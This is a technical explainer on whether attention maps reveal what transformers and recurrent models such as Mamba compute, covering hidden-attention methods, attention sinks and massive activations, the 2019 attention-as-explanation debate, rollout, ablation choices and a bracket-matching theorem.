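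Mamba also has many more maps than a transformer. It has a separate matrix for each channel, and each of these is a sum of matrices, one for each number in the state. A small image model based on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. Ali and colleagues estimate that the ratio of matrices in a Mamba layer to those in an attention layer is roughly 100 times the state size. Mamba-2 reduces the number by grouping channels into heads.

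The matrix T covers only the recurrence. Before the recurrence, a Mamba layer applies a short convolution that typically mixes each token with the three before it, so the column labelled "cat" in a plot of T can also contain information from the words before "cat". After the recurrence, a gate multiplies the output at each token. If the gate is near zero, a bright row in the plot contributes almost nothing to the layer's output.

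### Three ways to compute the map

The hidden-attention method plots T alone. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, add the missing parts as further matrices:

```
H = gate × T × activation × convolution
```

The convolution is a narrow Toeplitz band. The activation and the gate are diagonal matrices that rescale the columns and rows of T, respectively. The same construction works for Mamba-2 and for two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. It still gives a separate matrix for each channel or head.

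Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, compute one number for each pair of tokens in a layer. Their method, LaTIM, has three steps:

1. Split the output of the convolution into the parts that came from each original token.
2. Pass each part through the recurrence, the gate and the layer's output matrix, which combines the channels.
3. Add up everything that token j contributes to token i. The result is a vector, and its length gives the brightness of the cell.

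This is close to weighting an attention map by the size of the value vectors. The decomposition is not exact, because the convolution is followed by an activation function, SiLU, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For parts of 1 and −1, for example, SiLU of the sum is 0, but the separate SiLUs, 0.73 and −0.27, add up to 0.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each part anyway, because this gave the smallest error among the approximations they tried. The error grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer model to 0.57 in the last third. Retraining the model without the activation made the decomposition exact and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4).

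### How well the three methods work

Ali and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues tested their maps mainly on image classifiers. They combined the maps with gradients to rank the parts of an image by relevance, then masked pixels in that order and recorded the average accuracy. They also checked whether the highlighted pixels belonged to the object. The first two columns are for the same type of Mamba model, and the last is for a transformer:

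| Test | Hidden attention | Unified | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Masking the least relevant pixels first (higher is better) | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Pixels correctly assigned to object or background | 74.7% | 79.6% | 79.3% |

The useful comparison is within Mamba. Ali and colleagues point out that these scores do not rank different models by how explainable they are, because a model can score lower in both masking tests simply by being more sensitive to masked patches.

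Wolf and colleagues also removed parts of their formula. Without the convolution, the share of correct pixels fell from 79.6% to 70.0%, and without the gate it fell to 75.1%. Removing the activation made little difference. The recurrence alone gave 72.4%, so removing only the convolution lowered the score more than removing everything except the recurrence. By contrast, with raw maps the unified formula barely changed this score (67.66% against 67.64%), although it clearly improved two others. The quality of an explanation evidently depends on both the map and the method built on it.

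Pitorro and Treviso chose a task with a known answer. They trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator, so the map should have a diagonal linking each copied token to its source. They counted the neighbouring diagonals as correct too. On Mamba-2, LaTIM had an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. On the original Mamba, the scores were closer, at 0.41 and 0.36.

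A second test compared maps of translation models with word alignments. At each method's best layer, the error rate was between 0.35 and 0.52 for LaTIM and between 0.69 and 0.85 for hidden attention. Both tests assume that the model uses the route a person would expect, which is a safer assumption for copying than for translation. The comparison also omits the unified method, so it is unclear how much of LaTIM's advantage comes from restoring the convolution and the gate, and how much from combining the channels.

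A plot can also mislead readers about a model's failure. In one test, a Mamba-2 model had to retrieve the number paired with one of several keys, and it gave the wrong number. The LaTIM map showed that the model did not focus consistently on the right key. Pitorro and Treviso report that hidden attention did not show this and often highlighted misleading tokens.

### Maps that look alike

Ali and colleagues compared maps from a 130-million-parameter Mamba with maps from Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection. They judged the maps similar, with links between distant tokens becoming more visible in deeper layers of both models. In image models, both kinds of map had bands one image row apart, because each patch comes one row's length after the patch directly above it in the sequence. Wolf and colleagues found similarities in larger models too, although RWKV's maps had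 distinct horizontal tiles and Mamba's were more continuous.

Some of this resemblance comes from the plotting. Both groups showed the transformers' weights after softmax, but took absolute values of the recurrent models' matrices and rescaled each one from 0 to 1. This removes negative signs and differences in scale, two of the main ways the matrices differ. The plots covered only 64 tokens in the first study and 32 in the second, and neither group measured the similarity. Ali and colleagues add that some columns that looked diffuse in their plots had little activity before rescaling.

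Such maps can still help diagnose a problem when another test supports them. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mamba model trained to recall values from key-value pairs that always came at the start of the text. Its accuracy was 99.7% with the pairs at the start, 15.4% with them at the end and 22.4% with them scattered. When the pairs were at the end, the map of layer 22 stayed bright at the start. A model trained on scattered pairs scored at least 78% on all three arrangements. The map suggested that the first model had learned to look in a fixed place instead of finding the pairs by their content, and the accuracy figures support this.

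### Induction through a convolution

Induction is a good test of whether similar plots imply similar components, because researchers understand the transformer circuit well. In that circuit, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues looked for an equivalent circuit in Mamba-130M.

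They used texts of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. They replaced internal values along one path at a time with values from a text that had a different token in place of A or B, and measured how far the logit of B fell:

1. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A had the largest effect. Layer 20 had a weaker one, and most other layers hardly mattered.
2. The important information entered that state at the token after B.
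3. It got there through the layer's short convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens. Changing either A or B in the blend had a large effect.

The convolution therefore joins A and B, the state stores the pair, and when A appears again, the layer retrieves B from the state. This takes one layer, whereas a transformer needs two attention heads in different layers. Wang and colleagues consider the algorithm the same, although they compared the two circuits only qualitatively.

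If a text repeats every N tokens, an induction head's stripe lies N − 1 tokens back. In a hidden-attention map of layer 17, the corresponding stripe should lie N − 2 tokens back, because Mamba stores the pair one token later. An induction score designed for transformers would average the wrong diagonal and could miss the stripe. Including the convolution in the map would spread the stripe over several neighbouring diagonals.

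Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared architectures directly. They trained small models on texts such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. They then corrupted the key (the first C) and restored the original vector at a single position, as it entered the second layer. If this recovers the answer, the information about the key was at that position. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the widest models. Based is a design that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention that corrects what its state already contains:

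| Model | Uncorrupted | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the query (last C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the attention model and Based, the first layer attaches the key to its value and the second layer finds that value, whereas in Mamba and DeltaNet the first layer does both. Arora and colleagues found that the convolution in Mamba's layers moves the key's information forward, which agrees with the result for Mamba-130M. Mamba could not learn the task without the convolution or with one that covered only a single token, but a width of two tokens was enough.

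Without convolutions, Mamba still learned a second task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. It did so with a two-layer mechanism like the one in attention models. So the same architecture can solve a retrieval task with different parts, depending on which are available.

### Spikes before full-attention layers

Many recent models, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, are hybrids that place a few ordinary attention layers, or full-attention layers, among linear-attention or state-space layers. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in hybrids with few full-attention layers, the largest activation rises to a peak just before each full-attention layer and drops afterwards, whereas in ordinary transformers it stays level through the middle of the model.

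One test tracked the token that received the most attention in the full-attention layers and recorded its largest absolute value in every layer. It then checked whether this value peaked in the last layer of each run of linear layers, directly before full attention. It did so 99.4% to 100% of the time in ten models, which covered five kinds of linear attention in two sizes, with one full-attention layer in every 12. The test used 500 texts of five types, including code and mathematics.

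Choosing one of the 11 linear layers at random would give about 9%. But a value that grew slowly and steadily would also score 100%, so the percentage shows where the peak is, not how sharp it is. Su and colleagues measured sharpness separately and found that the peaks stood out more on the sink token than on other tokens.

The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Two of the model families, Nemotron-H and Zamba2, use Mamba-2 layers, so the spikes are not specific to linear attention. The spikes' positions were more stable than their heights.

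### From spikes to plateaus

When full-attention layers are closer together, the value no longer drops between them, and the spikes merge into a plateau. Su and colleagues measured this by dividing the value in the layers between two spikes by the height of the lower spike. In the larger models, the averages were:

| Full-attention layers | Share of the spike that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 7% to 27% |
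| 1 in 6 | 27% to 60% |
| 1 in 3 | 78% to 93% |

With full attention in every layer, the plot becomes level, as in a standard transformer. The table somewhat exaggerates the change. The measure covers ten layers between spikes in the first row but only one in the last, so the value has less opportunity to fall in the last row. Still, that one layer comes directly after full attention, where the value drops in the sparser models.

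A trace of a single channel in one model showed that layer 11 wrote the spike, the full-attention layer 12 used the token with the spike as a sink, and an update of the opposite sign in layer 12 cancelled most of the spike. LLaMA2-7B also cancels its spike, but only near the end of the model. Su and colleagues suggest that plateaus are spikes that are cancelled later, and the plots are consistent with this.

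### Moving, gating and deleting the spikes

Public models differ in many ways, so Su and colleagues also trained hybrids from scratch with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that Qwen3.5 uses. These 24-layer models differed only in whether their single full-attention layer came early, in the middle or late. The spike moved with that layer, which is strong evidence that the layer's position determines where the spike forms. With the layer in the middle, the spike was already visible after 1 billion tokens of training.

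They then added output gates to the full-attention layers. This made the spikes much smaller, as Qiu and colleagues had found in ordinary transformers, but a small peak remained in the same place. Removing the gates from the linear layers made the spikes only moderately larger, even though this changed many more layers. The spikes thus seem to depend mainly on what the full-attention layers need.

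To test whether the spikes matter, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero at the input to every full-attention layer in six trained Gated DeltaNet hybrids. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, and the relative loss in individual models ranged from 21.9% to 63.6%. Accuracy fell most on retrieval. On the hardest of three tests that hide a fact in a long text, it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while on a common-sense test it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%.

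The researchers ran further controls, mostly on the two models with the densest full attention. Deleting four random values left performance near normal. Replacing the spikes with the channel's mean, which also flattens them, still reduced retrieval accuracy, so the unnatural zeros are not the only cause of the damage. Deleting a spike also makes all the token's other values larger after normalisation, but substantial losses remained when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed. None of these tests kept the spikes at a constant height. Doing so in LLaMA2 preserved performance completely, and repeating the experiment on hybrids would show whether their spikes also act as a fixed bias.

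Su and colleagues also did the opposite, filling the gaps between spikes to hold the first token's values at a plateau. This raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% without retraining, though most of the gain came from two tasks. The method requires running the model normally first to get the spikes' heights.

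## Does a high attention weight show that a token mattered?

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, but a heatmap shows only the weights. The row worked out by hand earlier had weights of 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22. Suppose that each token's value is a single number:

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
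| 3 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Output | | | 1.04 |

Token 1 has the brightest cell and contributes nothing, much like an attention sink. Token 4 supplies about 85% of the output.

Token 1 still affects the result, because removing it would increase the other three weights and raise the output from 1.04 to about 2.7. Whether token 1 "mattered" therefore depends on whether we mean what it added to the output or how the output would change without it. Researchers argued about a similar ambiguity in 2019, mostly using models older than today's language models.

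### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer made a prediction from the average. Each prediction therefore had just one row of attention weights, which people often displayed by highlighting the words. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

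Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement for film reviews was only 0.37 in a BiLSTM. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Agreement was probably lower in the BiLSTM because its vector for each word also contains information from the surrounding words.

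They also argued that different weights should lead to different predictions. To test this, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model had attended strongly to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged. Every dataset had many such cases. The main exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

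In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them, using models that sorted questions by topic or predicted the star rating of a review. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the output layer again. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases it did not change the model's decision.

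They then removed items one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed. Removing them in order of gradient often changed the decision after fewer removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well or better. Both studies therefore suggest that mixing causes much of the problem, which is serious for transformers because every layer mixes tokens.

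### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text separately. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

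"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. The F1 score hardly changed on news topics, from 0.964 to 0.960, but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. If a model does equally well with uniform weights, showing that its weights can be rearranged without changing its predictions is weak evidence about attention in general.

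Next, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions while attending differently. This worked on all four of the remaining datasets, although the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting predictions. Finally, they gave each model's weights to a simple network that saw every word in isolation, and measured how well it classified the texts:

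| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On long film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original model, but its weights made the simple network perform worse. The original weights evidently contain information about which words are informative. This does not prove that the original model relied on those words, because weights can help the simple network without describing how the original model works.

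Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible (make sense to a person) or faithful (describe what the model did). They accepted that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

Later work also questioned the adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that requiring the adversary to copy the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, severely limits which weights it can find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the adversarial method to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rearranging attention may be easiest in simple classification tasks.

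None of the three 2019 studies tested a transformer language model, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads might behave differently. A language model has hundreds of attention maps, whereas these classifiers had one, and its residual stream carries information past every head. A bright cell in layer 5 is therefore separated from the output by much more computation than a highlighted word was in the classifiers.

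### Weighting the map by the values

One improvement is to plot what each token adds to the output instead of its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set the brightness of each cell to

```
‖ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) ‖ = Aᵢⱼ ‖ f(xⱼ) ‖
```

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In the example above, the cell for token 1 would turn black and the cell for token 4 would become the brightest.

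They tested this on BERT with 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The plain maps showed strong attention to the marker that separates the two paragraphs, but the weighted maps showed that it contributed little. The more attention the marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. The correction is therefore probably modest for ordinary words, and plain maps mislead most about markers and punctuation.

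Rarer words also had longer vectors (correlation 0.75), while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words like "the" through their value vectors.

A weighted map still ignores direction. If two tokens have equal weights and values of 3 and −3, both cells are bright but the tokens' contributions cancel. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

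Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) included direction in a score for whole heads in a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model's instructions. The score multiplies the size of a head's contribution by how far it pushes the output towards "attack" or "harmless". Removing the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks lost 257 detections in a dataset with about 10,000 attacks. Removing the top six by direction alone lost 161, and removing the top six by size alone lost 117. Combining the two was not always better. For heads chosen on harmless prompts, direction alone gave the largest drop in overall performance.

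### Attention rollout

Both plain and weighted maps cover one layer at a time, although in later layers each position already holds a mixture of many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the results:

```
R = (½A_L + ½I) ⋯ (½A₂ + ½I)(½A₁ + ½I)
```

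Here A₁ to A_L are the averaged maps of the L layers, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream because it carries over each token's existing information.

For example, suppose a model has two layers, and in both of them tokens 2 and 3 attend only to the token before them. Row 3 of R is then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A quarter of token 3's final vector comes from token 1 through token 2, although token 3 never attends to token 1.

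*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout assumes tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the differences between heads, and it gives the residual stream half of every mixture, regardless of its actual share in the model.

Attention sinks make these omissions worse. Suppose that in every layer, each token after the first places 90% of its attention on the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Each layer multiplies the other tokens' combined share by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After 12 layers, that share is 0.55¹², or less than 0.1%. Rollout would attribute over 99.9% of every later token's vector to the first token, even if the first token's value vector were zero and the heads had added nothing.

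Real models show something similar. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six language models, including versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

Evidence that rollout works is mixed. The 2020 paper found that rollout matched gradients and the effect of hiding each token more closely than raw attention did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these checks all depended on the same model and that none used a benchmark where the relevant parts of the input were known independently.

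*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested an image model by deleting image regions in order of their supposed importance. Rollout, which combines attention across layers, scored 0.221, and a random order scored 0.480 (lower is better). In a follow-up test, the last layer's attention alone scored 0.367 and full rollout scored 0.211, so combining the layers helped. But on MVTec, a collection of photographs for finding manufacturing defects, both attention methods did worse than RISE, which hides parts of the image and does not use attention.

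### Moving attention in language models

More recent studies have compared attention patterns when a model succeeds and when it fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to say a particular word. The word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the model's attention when the model said the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could easily hide different behaviour in a few heads.

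*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) partly addressed this by selecting the heads that contributed most to the output. Even then, features such as the sharpness of attention explained at most 8% of the variation in whether answers were reliable. Attention was still necessary for correct answers, which is possible because a process can be essential on every input and look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

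Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to make models attend more to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They hypothesised that these tokens pass context along a sentence, so attending to them more should improve predictions. They added a constant to the attention logit of every function token, in every head and layer of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models, and then measured whether the attention had moved.

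With the largest constant, 2, average attention to function tokens five places back rose by 16% in OPT, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in the smaller Llama, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These are relative increases in small weights, so the model did not redirect 16% to 24% of all its attention. The predicted improvement mostly failed to appear:

| Model | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
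| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Worse by up to 5.0 points, in only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

This is evidence against a simple rule that more attention to a useful token means better predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the weights don't matter. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to every token without the bonus, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. This would make sense if function tokens already held most of the attention in those rows, but the change may also have only partly taken effect. Dangal and Shakya did not check whether attention moved at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of improvement matters most. A bonus in every head could also help some heads and disrupt others. When Crosbie and Shutova blocked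 specific cells in a few induction heads, accuracy fell sharply.

A second experiment tested whether models whose attention fades faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Dangal and Shakya conclude that fading does not predict retrieval, but in their figures the models whose attention faded less retrieved more accurately. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen from its five-token level by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller Llama and 82% in OPT, and the models ranked the right name above three distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively. With only three models, differences in size and training could explain this. Within OPT, however, retrieval improved from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while attention declined. This is evidence against a direct link, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

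Their best evidence that function tokens do something useful comes from adding new ones. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. They suggest that a comma helps because the model stores information at its position, rather than because of how much attention it receives. But the content words were inserted at random places, so part of the difference may come from placement.

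### Zero and mean ablation can name different heads

Removing a head seems to avoid these problems, but the result depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose that a model has two heads and reads two texts:

| | Output on text 1 | Output on text 2 | Change if set to zero | Change if set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks head A first and mean ablation ranks head B first, but neither ranking is wrong. Head A, like massive activations, adds a constant that the rest of the model may depend on, while head B carries information about the text. Anyone who calls a head "important" should therefore say which of these they mean.

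Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows that the model needed the component's information.

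To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by training. This constant contains no information about the particular text, so any extra damage from using zero (zero ablation) or the average output (mean ablation) must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came from spoofing.

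They also compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The correlation with the careful method's ranking of components was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the best constant. The careful method needs a matching sentence for every input, which is easy to write for names but not for most behaviour. The best constant also has a limitation, because it would show no damage from removing head A.

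The choice of ablation method also affects the size of the reported mechanism. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to preserve performance when it set the rest to zero than when it replaced them with averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran its main experiments with zero ablation and repeated them with mean ablation. Repeating an experiment with a second method is an easy check, and a head that matters under only one method needs further investigation.

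Even with a perfect replacement, removing heads one at a time would not reveal backups. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Testing them separately would therefore make both look unimportant. Bouger and colleagues suspect that such backups explain why removing their top heads had only a moderate effect, but they did not test this. One way to test for backups is to remove heads in every combination, although five heads already require 31 tests.

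### Removal, decoding, restoration and transfer

Researchers often say that a head performs a particular operation, such as addition. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four tests that could support such a claim:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: the behaviour gets worse without the head | The behaviour depends on the head | What the head contributes |
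| Decoding: a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Restoration: putting the head's normal output back repairs the damage | At which positions the model needs it | Whether it holds an operation or general context |
| Transfer: the head's output from one prompt makes the model do that operation in another | The operation can move between these prompts | Whether it would work elsewhere |

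Quirke applied them to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of short problem, including arithmetic, dates and clock times. One case in Qwen involved adding and subtracting times:

1. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which leaves about 15% of the original probability. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486.
2. Information about the task was readable from the heads. Across the three models, classifiers identified the kind of problem with 76% to 93% accuracy.
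3. For the leading head, restoring its normal output on the tokens of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it on the answer tokens repaired only 6%.
4. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209.

A control showed that the last result was not a transfer of addition in particular. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338, so the head's output had carried over something more general about the source prompt, such as its numbers or format. Without the control, the experiment would have seemed to confirm the claim.

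None of the heads Quirke put through the transfer test passed cleanly, including eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the other three tests. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems per type. The removal step also used zero ablation, so some of the damage that restoration repaired may have been spoofing. If so, the first and third tests are less independent than they look, because restoring the normal output also removes the unnatural zeros.

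A failed transfer does not prove that a head holds no operation, since the test may not be sensitive enough to detect one. Quirke checked the test's sensitivity with a function vector already known to carry a task. Adding it to Qwen's residual stream raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The head experiments used prompts that named a competing operation, so they may have failed because the transfer could not override the explicit instruction.

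## Does a readable pattern show what a head or a model computes?

Nobody knows in advance what a language model's attention maps should look like, so it is hard to tell whether a readable map reflects the method the model uses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* by choosing a task with a textbook solution. They use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component at a time, such as a single attention map or weight matrix.

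### Predicting the next bracket

The task is to continue a string of brackets in which every bracket closes in the right order, as in `[()]` but not `([)]`. After `[()[]`, only the first bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket has to be `]`. Programmers solve this with a stack. They put each opening bracket on top of the stack and remove it when its closing bracket appears, so the top bracket is always the next one to close.

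A transformer could do the same by attending from each token to the most recent bracket that is still open. Its map would look like this, where # is a high weight:

```
          [  (  )  [  ]
row 1  [  #
row 2  (  .  #
row 3  )  #  .  .
row 4  [  .  .  .  #
row 5  ]  #  .  .  .  .
```

Earlier researchers had reported stack-like maps in trained models. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model that solves the task has to have one.

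### Matched brackets have to cancel

They analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). They proved that if such a model predicts perfectly on texts of every length, the two brackets of a matched pair must cancel each other out in the second layer.

The proof inserts matched pairs, `()`, into the middle of a text. However many pairs are inserted, the same bracket has to close next. But each pair adds the same vector u to the head's output before normalisation, so β pairs change the output from v to v + βu. The model then rescales this sum to a fixed length. Unless u is zero, βu eventually becomes much larger than v, so rescaling leaves little of v, the part that depends on the bracket still open.

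For example, let the first coordinate of v be 1 if the next closing bracket is `]` and −1 if it is `)`, and let each inserted pair add 0.5 to the second coordinate. After 100 pairs, the two cases are (1, 50) and (−1, 50). Rescaling them to length 1 gives roughly (0.02, 1) and (−0.02, 1). With more pairs they become practically identical and later layers cannot give them different predictions, so a perfect model needs u = 0.

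This has to hold whichever closing bracket the model has just read. The weights on an opening bracket and its partner must therefore keep a fixed ratio, which gives a condition on the logits:

```
logit(q, opening bracket) − logit(q, its partner) = c
```

Here q is the attending closing bracket, and c may vary between matched pairs but not with q. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It does not require a high weight on the last open bracket, and many maps that look nothing like a stack satisfy it.

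### Solving the task with even attention

The extreme case is a model whose logits are all zero. Every difference is then 0, so the balance condition holds. Each token spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, and the map is the same diffuse triangle for every text of the same length. The model can still solve the task:

1. In the first layer, each opening bracket has a value of 1 and each closing bracket has a value of −1. Their average is the depth divided by the number of tokens. A special token at the start of the text supplies the scale needed to recover the depth.
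2. In the second layer, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction. An opening bracket adds this direction and its partner subtracts it. For `[()[]`, everything cancels except the direction of the first bracket.
3. The feed-forward block reads which brackets are still open and selects the deepest.

The value vectors and the feed-forward blocks perform the whole computation, and the attention map doesn't show how the model solves the task. Wen and colleagues trained models with their attention fixed in this way, and the models were more than 99% accurate.

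### The maps of trained models

Wen and colleagues tested whether training finds the other solutions that were proved to exist. They trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four brackets open at once. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention maps were not stack-like. The maps changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and even the random starting weights.

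The researchers measured the variation by adding up the squared differences between two maps across all cells. Across 40 random starts, the average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. Models that do the same job equally well can thus have maps that differ almost as much as random ones. The variation fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output, so it is not inevitable.

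Readable maps can also mislead. In another experiment, a four-layer model learned to output its input unchanged, with over 96% accuracy. One layer's map showed clear attention to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The residual stream carries each token's identity to the output, so the model could copy its input without using attention.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes a particular first layer and perfect predictions at every length, although a second theorem gives an approximate version for limited lengths. The proof that balance is sufficient also assumes a six-layer feed-forward network and normalisation placed differently from GPT models. With the GPT placement, matched pairs still have to cancel, but the guaranteed solution for unlimited length no longer works. Wen and colleagues argue that larger models only add solutions, because extra layers can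 pass their input through unchanged.

The trained models did not fully meet the balance condition and did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets. Training them to give the same predictions when a balanced string was added before the text improved both balance and accuracy on long texts. Balance depends on the weights and value vectors together, so it was more useful here than how the attention map looked.

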